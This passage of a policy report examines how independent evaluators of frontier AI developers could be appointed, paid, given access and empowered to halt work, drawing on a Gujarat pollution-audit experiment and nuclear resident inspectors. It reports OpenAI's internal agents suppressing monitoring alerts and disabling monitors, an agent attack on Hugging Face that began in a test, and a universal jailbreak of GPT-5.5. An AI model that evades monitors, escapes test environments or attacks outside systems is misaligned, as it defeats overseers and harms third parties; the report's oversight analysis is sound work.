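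Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors often did not take all the measurements.

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
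- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, averaging 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The study calls these back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

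Near the end of the second year, the colleges back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. They found 56 percent of pollutant readings within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported about 85 percent. The gap of 29 percentage points is the study's measure of false reporting. Auditors also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking unusually clean.

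Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms audited plants in both groups, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that false reports fell simply because the new rules attracted more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to impose severe penalties for large violations. It threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in under 10 percent of cases where pollution exceeded the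 limit by less than half, but in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was above ten times the limit.

The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme values, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they think the high readings were genuine.

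They also cannot tell which part of the package helped most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new scheme became eligible for it at the same time. The results might also fade over time, for instance if the colleges doing the back-checks started colluding with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors were certified, faced a limit on repeat appointments and could be struck off, but their audits were still unreliable. A government that accredits AI auditors but lets developers choose among them could have the same problem. The regulator's response to a bad report also matters. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants had reason to clean up because they could lose their electricity, while Illinois's small fines give a frontier developer far less reason to change.

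The comparison is weaker on measurement. A second team can sample the same waste water with the same kind of instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. Nobody has set a limit for how deceptive a model may be, and two careful, honest teams could test the same model and disagree. A bonus for matching the second team might lead evaluators to choose familiar tests even when an unusual one would find more.

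Back-checks could still work for narrower claims. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first evaluator's tests on the same checkpoint, or try to break out of a test environment that the first had called sealed.

Random assignment is also harder with fewer evaluators. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms doing much the same job, whereas the organisations that evaluate frontier models specialise. Apollo Research mostly studies deception, SecureBio studies biological risks, and Transluce emphasises methods that examine a model's internal workings. A lottery among them could assign SecureBio to test a model for deception, which would be a poor use of its staff. It would make more sense to draw among teams qualified for the same job, or to use the lottery only for back-checks.

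There is also no evidence that the AI evaluators falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did. Their careers rest on published research, so they are more likely to soften a conclusion or leave out an awkward test, and a back-check would often miss both.

### Other ways to appoint and pay

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Developer | Developer | The evaluator wants the contract again |
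| Government agency | Government | Taxpayers | Political pressure and uncompetitive salaries |
| Accredited private body | Usually the developer, from an approved list | Usually the developer | Developers can look for the most lenient body on the list |
| Common pool | The pool's managers | Developers, through a levy | Developers may control the pool |
| Random assignment | A lottery among qualified evaluators | Preferably a common pool | Few evaluators can do each job |
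| Philanthropy | Evaluator and developer by agreement | Donors | No right of entry, and donors may have ties to developers |

A government agency does not need to win its next contract from the developer. The UK AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, which makes it larger than the specialist nonprofits, though its American counterpart has far fewer resources. But agencies depend on politicians, who may badly want the domestic AI industry to succeed. The Gujarat case also gives some reason for caution, because the court introduced private audits after people had lost faith in the government's own inspections.

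Under accreditation, such as the FRONTIER Act's licensing of verifiers, private bodies carry out the evaluations. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on developers for revenue might start "rubber-stamping". But the threat of losing a licence is weak unless somebody checks the evaluators' work. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of listed American companies. The new body could set standards and revoke accreditation, using evidence from back-checks like those in Gujarat.

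Koivula and Tlaie favour a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each large company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. Assessors working with a single company would rotate after a set period. If contributions were voluntary, a company could stop paying after a harsh assessment, so it would be safer to require them by law.

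Capital spending is an awkward basis for the levy because it covers only the chips and buildings that a company buys, and many developers rent theirs. The same rate would raise about $4.5 million if applied to all of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 ($8.95 billion). METR alone announced new funding commitments of around $71 million over six months. Raising that much from Anthropic's spending would take a rate of about 0.8 percent, which would still be a small cost next to its spending on chips.

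Insurers could also pay the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues argue that an insurer has a financial reason to want an accurate account of the risk. This arrangement depends on developers being able to buy insurance, which Koivula and Tlaie expect to be difficult for harms that could be global. They want clearer liability laws to give developers a stronger reason to insure and to seek evaluation.

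Philanthropy pays for much of the independent evaluation done today. In 2024 a group of donors committed about $38 million to METR and the research organisation RAND to develop and run evaluations (RAND, 2024). Koivula and Tlaie call this kind of funding unpredictable and too small for the whole field. METR also earns a small income from a contract with the European AI Office.

Donors can have conflicts of interest too. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The writer Kevin Bass alleges that METR gets money from foundations linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without checking it, and quoted Moskovitz saying he gets no personal benefit from the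 shares. METR's ban on company money does not by itself address donors' investments. Publishing large donors' holdings in AI companies would let outsiders judge whether those holdings create a conflict.

### Whether enough evaluators exist

One objection to mandatory evaluation is that too few people could do it well. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 in January. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months, which would be around a third of its January staff.

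Embedded evaluation needs more people than occasional testing. If ten developers each had to host three teams of six, covering security, misuse and the model's own behaviour, they would need 180 evaluators, not counting anyone who repeated the work to check it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks about barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but prevent specialists with rare skills from covering several companies at once.

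More funding does not immediately produce more evaluators. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its recent fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Evaluators can give some of the work to AI agents. The outside researchers in the Hugging Face inquiry did this because they had so much material to read. Mother Jones reported their warning that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

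Supporters of a mandate can reply that it would create the missing evaluators, since a firm date for the first audits would give companies a reason to train people. The sector is already growing without one:

- METR's $71 million in commitments compares with contributions of $13.6 million in the whole of 2024.
- Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, went from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round.
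- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage launched in January, is working on audit standards, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

A small group can also assess several companies at once. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a single risk assessment that examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All this is decent evidence that a mandate would attract money and junior staff, but weaker evidence that there would be enough people with the experience to lead an investigation by January 2028, when Illinois's audit requirement begins.

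Boiler inspection is an older example of a profession that grew from almost nothing. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery killed one person and injured several others in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie trace the first TÜV, or technical inspection association, to this group. TÜV organisations later expanded into vehicles and medical devices. The association resembles a common pool, because an inspector who works for many owners depends less on any one of them.

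However, boiler owners had good reasons to want strict inspections. An explosion could destroy the owner's business, and an association that insured boilers stood to lose money if its inspectors missed a fault. By contrast, much of the harm from an AI model could fall on people outside the company. A qualified technician could also have spotted the fault in the brewery's boiler, whereas AI evaluators are still developing their tests. And the entrepreneurs started the association themselves, so the story is better evidence for pooling than for a mandate.

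The Gujarat case is closer to a test of the mandate argument. After the court required audits, private firms supplied them but often skipped some of the measurements. When the experiment offered a higher fee, more auditors volunteered than it needed. A mandate can attract auditors, but whether they do the audits properly depends heavily on who chooses them and what they earn.

A legislature worried about the shortage could start by requiring less demanding audits of the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues think the field could probably manage this by drawing on people from related professions. The legislature could then require deeper audits as more teams gained experience. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice instead requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators, at least to the extent that they can find qualified ones. Companies therefore don't have to hire evaluators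 they can't find, but a reluctant company has a reason not to look very hard.

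## What evaluators can see and do inside the facility

Embedded evaluators mostly work in the developer's offices rather than where the chips are housed. What they can learn depends on which models, files and people the developer lets them access. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, and the published terms describe the work in fair detail. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce are nonprofit or specialist evaluators. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, sells tools for interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations.

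| Evaluator | Task | Access | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its own priorities within the run |
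| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitor training runs and help fix unwanted behaviour | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |

The terms come from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length, and from announcements by two of the evaluators, Apollo Research (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026) and Transluce (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Apollo's assignment is worth following in full because it covers training, testing and internal use.

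### Agreeing on the scope

The developer and the evaluator first have to agree on what the evaluator will investigate. Apollo's team will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to defeat the controls on itself or its successors. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

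All four involve events that can happen before release. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before the public did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only that checkpoint also misses weak procedures around the model, such as monitors that do not cover everywhere it runs.

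Evaluators want a scope loose enough to follow up surprises, while developers worry that an open-ended search would take up their researchers' time and expose unrelated projects. The scope agreed between METR and OpenAI was closer to what OpenAI wanted. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is smaller. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two agreeing on its scope.

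A narrow scope makes a small team more likely to finish. But a developer could use it to steer evaluators away from a known weakness, and readers might take a good result on one training run as a good result for the company. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

### Checkpoints, records and code

Suppose Apollo's team wants to know whether reinforcement learning taught a model to evade monitoring. The team could give the same tasks to a checkpoint from before that stage and one from after it, and count how often each tries to evade the monitor. If the later checkpoint tries more often, the team would look through the training tasks to see whether evasion had earned high scores. It would also want the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, and the records of what the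 model did when staff used it for real work.

Missing records can ruin any of these comparisons. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but needed six days over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Less experienced investigators might not have noticed the gaps. Letting evaluators search the system that stores the records is therefore much safer than giving them a folder of records.

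OpenAI gave outside evaluators deeper access in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff's knowledge of the monitoring system. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (Soni and Mehraj) reports that OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

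Giving evaluators access at this stage could expose the developer's model and methods. Anyone who copies a checkpoint has the model, and training code and data could show a rival how to build a better one. Having evaluators work on company laptops makes copying harder but cannot stop them from remembering a good idea. Reuters reports that companies and evaluators have discussed having company employees watch embedded teams as they work. This monitoring would also show the company what a team was about to find.

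Evaluators also have information to keep secret, mainly their test questions. A developer that sees the questions could train its model on them, perhaps by accident, and the next score would mean little. Secure computing lets evaluators run a test without showing the developer the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute, and quotes Google DeepMind researchers who say that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. This method works for a fixed list of questions but is much less suited to an open-ended search through training records.

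Evaluators who have access to early checkpoints still need to test the final version. The UK AI Security Institute spent six hours attacking the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past them on any request. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration to confirm this.

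### Enough time to test

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the evaluator gave it poor instructions. Evaluators therefore try to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They rewrite instructions, give the model better software tools, let it make many attempts, and sometimes train it further so that it stops refusing. If they only have time to rewrite instructions, they will tend to underestimate what the model can do.

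Evaluators often have very little time. SecureBio, the biology evaluator, agreed on five business days of access to GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four, even after cutting back its plans. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, states that they often need 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

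The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as an indication of adequate time for most evaluations. Companies that sign the Code agree to give evaluation teams enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated tests. They also agree to provide suitable access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal signals and versions with fewer safeguards. The Code doesn't set a compute budget in accelerator-hours, so a company and an evaluator can easily disagree about how much computing power is enough.

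A law could instead reserve a fixed fraction of each training run's compute for the inspectors. Take a run that uses 50,000 accelerators for 90 days, half the chips at the example facility:

50,000 × 24 × 90 = 108 million accelerator-hours.

One percent of this is 1.08 million accelerator-hours, or 500 chips running for the whole 90 days. An evaluator who had to use it all in 20 business days (28 calendar days) would need about 1,600 chips at once. An evaluator with only the six calendar days that SecureBio had would need 7,500 chips, and would probably still be writing its test software when the time ran out. A compute budget is therefore of limited use unless the evaluator also gets a minimum period to use it.

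The delay to the developer would be small. If the 500 chips were taken from the training run, and the run's speed depended only on the number of chips, training would finish about 22 hours later.

#### What 1 percent could find

A large budget is most useful for finding rare behaviour. Assume that one attempt at a long task takes two accelerator-hours. The budget then pays for 540,000 attempts. If the model never misbehaves in *n* independent attempts, the evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that its true rate of misbehaviour on those tasks is below roughly 3/*n*:

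3 ÷ 540,000 = 1 in 180,000.

With 3,000 attempts, the evaluator could rule out only misbehavior that occurs more often than once in 1,000 attempts. Even the stronger result would be consistent with up to five agents misbehaving each day at a company that ran a million such tasks daily.

Somebody also has to read the results. If software flagged one attempt in a thousand and each transcript took half an hour to check, a team of six would need a little over a week to get through the 540 transcripts.

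The calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble real work and that the model treats them alike. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often thought about how a test worked heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which complicates the usual worry that models behave well only when watched. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were informative, but the rates did not carry over directly from tests to real use. An evaluator with records of real use can measure the gap between the two.

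The evaluators' budget can be compared with what OpenAI's own researchers use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. For a team of six over 85 working days, that comes to about $1.2 million at the median and $11.7 million at the 90th percentile. The 1 percent budget would be worth $3.2 million at an assumed $3 per accelerator-hour. Evaluators with the right to work like OpenAI researchers might therefore need a budget of the same order for coding agents alone, before running any large training experiments.

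OpenAI will cover Transluce's compute and provide compute to Apollo. Reserving a fixed fraction of each run's compute would make such support less dependent on the company's goodwill, but it would give the most to evaluators of the largest runs, which are not always the riskiest. A small run that teaches an existing model to hack could require far more than 1 percent of its compute for evaluation.

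### Talking to staff

Records show what happened, but employees can often explain why and mention things the evaluator did not know to ask about. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes this case in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). For example, an engineer might say that a monitor fails every few days or that a team stopped using it because it slowed them down.

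Apollo can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. None of the four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Von Arx.

Apollo also cannot publish information based on a conversation unless Apollo can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

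The developer can reasonably worry that an employee may be wrong, know only one part of a system, or reveal a trade secret in passing. Attestation protects against a careless remark becoming an official finding. Approval in advance is harder to defend, because the company may be least willing to approve the employees with the worst news. An evaluator could handle both problems by choosing whom to interview, keeping names confidential, and letting the company correct factual errors before publication.

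These rules are more sensitive because OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the METR report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. The researchers say that the November rules make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide, and that the company has backed away from its promise of access.

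One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. His account is evidence about the negotiations, but it does not show whether the dismissals were justified, and thezvi also leaves that open. Either way, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs may well be more careful with the next evaluator.

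### The draft and the redactions

The developer reads the evaluators' draft report before any version is published. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. Under their scheme, the board, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

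A trade secret can also be evidence of a risk. Suppose a model learned to hide its reasoning because of the way OpenAI scored its answers. The scoring method might be valuable to competitors, but without seeing it, a reader can't judge whether the proposed fix will work.

In September Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the sources said Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October.

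Anthropic said that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

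According to Soni and Mehraj, OpenAI received a 61-page report from the summer pilot, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. The November terms improve on this by letting Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

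Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to OpenAI's redactions, and will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings. But Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would not learn of a serious problem it found in one of them, although the committee would.

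Evaluators may also soften a report themselves. METR and Redwood said they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by the findings and said that, apart from the redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. However, they said their drafting and redactions reflected a fear of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. A rule against editorial control would not remove that fear.

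### Employee-level access

On 12 September, Altman matched Amodei's pledge to give independent embedded evaluators the kind of access employees have. The November agreements provide much less. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The stated engagement lengths are six weeks and four months, OpenAI selects much of the material, and evaluators cannot browse internal messages.

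OpenAI points out that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and says it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also plans a second Transluce assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and information on how test results affect release decisions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's announcement presents the assessments as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord. The Accord commits OpenAI to much less than Altman pledged, so the company could satisfy it through these agreements and still break his pledge.

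"Employee-level" is also vague. A large company does not let every employee see every project, and a payroll clerk's access would be useless to METR. In October, METR suggested a better definition, quoted in Mother Jones, under which evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. By that definition, Apollo's team should be able to see whatever OpenAI's own researchers on subversion can see, and a rule could require the company to justify each exception.

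Anthropic has come closer to meeting the pledge with the six METR researchers it has admitted. But it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators, so they could have broad access without being fully free to publish.

### What different levels of access can establish

An evaluator who has used a public chatbot for a week and one who has searched a year of training records can both report that they found no problem. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

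At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the whole company. The auditor takes still less on trust at AAL-3 and AAL-4, and at AAL-4 it can rule out that the company has deceived it about anything important.

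Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now. The kinds of access below do not match the four levels exactly, but they show why more access supports stronger conclusions.

| What the evaluator can use | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
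|---|---|---|
| The public product | What an ordinary user can get the model to do | What the model could do without safeguards |
| A model with weaker safeguards and its raw reasoning | Abilities and behaviour in the tests tried | Whether the model behaves the same way in real work |
| Checkpoints and records chosen by the developer | When a behaviour appeared, and perhaps what caused it | Whether the developer left out a damaging record |
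| Searchable records, code, live monitors and freely chosen interviews | Whether safeguards work and staff follow the rules | Whether the company runs a hidden system elsewhere |
| Independent checks of all relevant chips and records | Whether important activity is missing from the company's account | How a future model will behave |

By this standard, the November agreements look like AAL-1 with unusually good access to some materials. METR's freedom to search within one run goes further, but none of the four agreements covers the whole company. Some findings also depend on OpenAI's own statements because of attestation.

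Brundage and colleagues note that the conclusions of even a strong audit may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software. They want reports to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and they want a conclusion to be considered out of date when one of its assumptions fails. Slow-moving matters such as governance could wait for a periodic review, while a new release or serious incident would trigger another evaluation. Automated monitoring would cover changes in between. A six-week visit can provide the periodic review, but not the evaluations triggered by releases and incidents or the monitoring between them.

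### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began posting resident inspectors at nuclear power plants in the late 1970s and has normally assigned at least two to each operating site. The inspectors are government employees, and the plant does not choose them. Federal regulations require the plant to give them office space and, once they meet security and safety requirements, the same immediate access as its regular employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

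Inspectors walk through the plant, watch the control room, attend meetings and read the plant's internal fault reports. Those reports contain some of the information an AI evaluator might get from a company's Slack messages. The commission publishes most inspection findings itself. A company can ask it to withhold trade secrets, but the commission decides whether the request is justified. OpenAI's evaluators have no comparable body outside the company and its foundation to rule on such requests.

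The commission has generally limited an inspector to seven years at one site, to reduce the risk that the inspector becomes too friendly with the staff. Evaluators who visit for six weeks or four months may instead leave just as they are starting to understand the company's systems. A longer posting with a fixed end date would help, though an AI evaluator's technical knowledge goes out of date much faster than a reactor inspector's.

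The comparison with reactor inspectors has limits because they check a plant against a licence and detailed technical rules, while much of an AI evaluator's job is to work out what to test. A developer can also copy a model to another site in hours, but a reactor stays in one place and changes slowly.

Permanent access does not guarantee that inspectors will find a serious fault, either. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the pressure. The damage had developed over years while resident inspectors were posted there. The commission had relied on the company's account of a part of the reactor that people seldom examined directly. In a 2006 settlement the operating company agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that the government could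 prove its employees had knowingly misled the commission.

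## What happens when an evaluation goes badly

A bad finding changes little unless someone can delay the work while a delay would still matter. A law could place hold points at four stages, which differ in what evaluators can examine and what the developer loses by waiting.

### Where to put the hold points

| Hold point | What evaluators can examine | Problems it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
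| Before a training run | Plans, security, test environments, the previous model | Weak protection against theft, unsealed test environments | Delay, though the chips can do other work |
| At set amounts of training compute | Checkpoints and training records | Dangerous abilities or habits that appear during training | Interruptions, or results that arrive late |
| Before internal deployment | A nearly finished model and the company's monitoring | Agents that get round controls on company systems | Staff keep using the older model |
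| Before release | The finished model and its safeguards | Misuse by customers | Lost sales |

Before a run starts, evaluators have no new model to test, so they have to judge the developer's preparations and predict what the model might be able to do. Refusing permission wastes the least money at this stage, but evaluators also know the least about the model.

Evaluators can test checkpoints during the training run. The run described earlier uses 50,000 accelerators for 90 days. Pausing it for three days after each of the first three quarters would leave accelerators idle for a total of 10.8 million accelerator-hours, a tenth of what the run uses. Evaluators could instead test a copy of the checkpoint while training continues. Few chips would then be idle, but the developer would complete another 31 percent of the run during a 20-business-day evaluation. An early checkpoint has also had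 little or no reinforcement learning, so it may look less capable than the finished model will be.

A hold before internal deployment applies before the model gets access to the company's own code and systems. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Evaluators might have found this if they had tested the agents against the monitors before deployment.

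It is hard to decide when internal deployment begins, because reinforcement learning and safety tests already involve running the model with software tools. The Hugging Face attack began in a test. A ban on all use before evaluation would also ban the evaluation. The law would have to allow work in sealed environments, and somebody would have to check that these were sealed before training started.

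Just before release, evaluators can test the model as customers will receive it. But by then the developer may have used it internally for months, and it may have been at risk of theft for as long. If a legislature could require only one full evaluation, the best time would probably be before internal deployment, with a shorter security check before training.

### From a finding to an order

An evaluator might report that a model evades its monitor in 2 percent of tests. Deciding whether that justifies stopping a training run means deciding how much risk the public should bear, so the decision belongs with an accountable agency or court, not the evaluator.

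The authority needs enough staff to use its power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require models to be evaluated by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to meet its deadlines, developers could therefore release models before their evaluations were finished.

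None of the laws described earlier contains a procedure for stopping a training run. A workable one might go like this:

1. The evaluator records the finding, repeats the test if it can do so safely, and tells the developer. If there is immediate danger, it tells the authority at the same time.
2. The developer has a few days to correct errors, supply missing records or propose a fix.
3. The evaluator sends the authority its evidence, the developer's answer and an estimate of its own confidence.
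4. The authority allows the work, sets conditions or orders a hold. Its order names the model and the activities that must stop, gives reasons and sets a review date.
5. The compute auditor checks that the work has stopped and has not resumed elsewhere.
6. The developer fixes the problem, appeals, or does both. The authority lifts the hold once the evaluator has tested the fix, or when an appeal succeeds.

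If an appeal suspends the order, a developer could finish a 90-day run before the court rules. If the order stays in force during the appeal, the developer could lose those same months because of an evaluator's mistake. A fast appeal, heard by a judge who can call on technical advisers, would reduce both risks.

### Letting the evaluator stop the work

The best reason to let evaluators halt work themselves is speed. California alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). An agency that took a week to study the evidence would have issued its order after the attack ended. An embedded evaluator watching the records might have acted within hours, without waiting for an official worried about offending an important company.

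However, a private organisation would be able to stop a company's most valuable project without answering to voters or a court. Critics would immediately attack its motives. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that Anthropic and people close to it control, one way or another, all the institutions that AI regulation would rely on. That charge is partisan and much too sweeping, but METR would still struggle to convince Google that it had stopped a Google model for purely technical reasons.

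Giving evaluators the power to halt work could also make evaluations worse. Engineers might avoid discussing minor faults with an evaluator who could stop their project immediately. An evaluator who feared a lawsuit over a mistaken halt might wait too long for proof of danger.

A short emergency power avoids most of this. The evaluator could stop work for 72 hours if an agent had left its test environment or someone was copying the model's weights, and the hold would lapse unless the authority confirmed it. A false alarm would idle 50,000 chips for at most 72 hours, or 3.6 million accelerator-hours. Slower problems, such as a badly argued risk report, would go through the ordinary procedure. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers establish clear ways for embedded evaluators to escalate concerns, which would be useful even if evaluators had no power to halt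 work.

### Cutting off the compute

If a developer ignores an order, the data centre operator can cut off the developer's access to its chips by suspending accounts, disconnecting the network or, as a last resort, switching off the power.

However, the operator may not know which chips to stop. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that training and answering customers look alike from outside. Suppose the operator of the example facility took back the 50,000 chips used for capability research and left the 45,000 that serve customers. The developer could move the training run to those 45,000 and let its paid service slow down.

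Cutting the fast links that join thousands of chips would be more selective, because pre-training depends on those links, while a model can usually serve customers on a much smaller group of chips. But small groups can also generate attempts for reinforcement learning, so part of that training could continue.

An operator also needs a legal order before it cuts off a tenant, because the tenant could otherwise sue for breach of contract. Ending the contract normally may take too long. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX require 90 days' notice, which is as long as the whole example run. The authority would have to send its order to every operator the developer uses, since the developer could otherwise restart from a checkpoint at another site. If the developer owns its chips, no separate operator can cut it off.

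### Amodei's proposal of 30 November

In June 2026, Amodei proposed that a government agency be able to block or pull dangerous models, and he compared the system to aircraft inspection. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that models, like aircraft, would have to pass technical inspections before release. His November outline extends to earlier stages of development.

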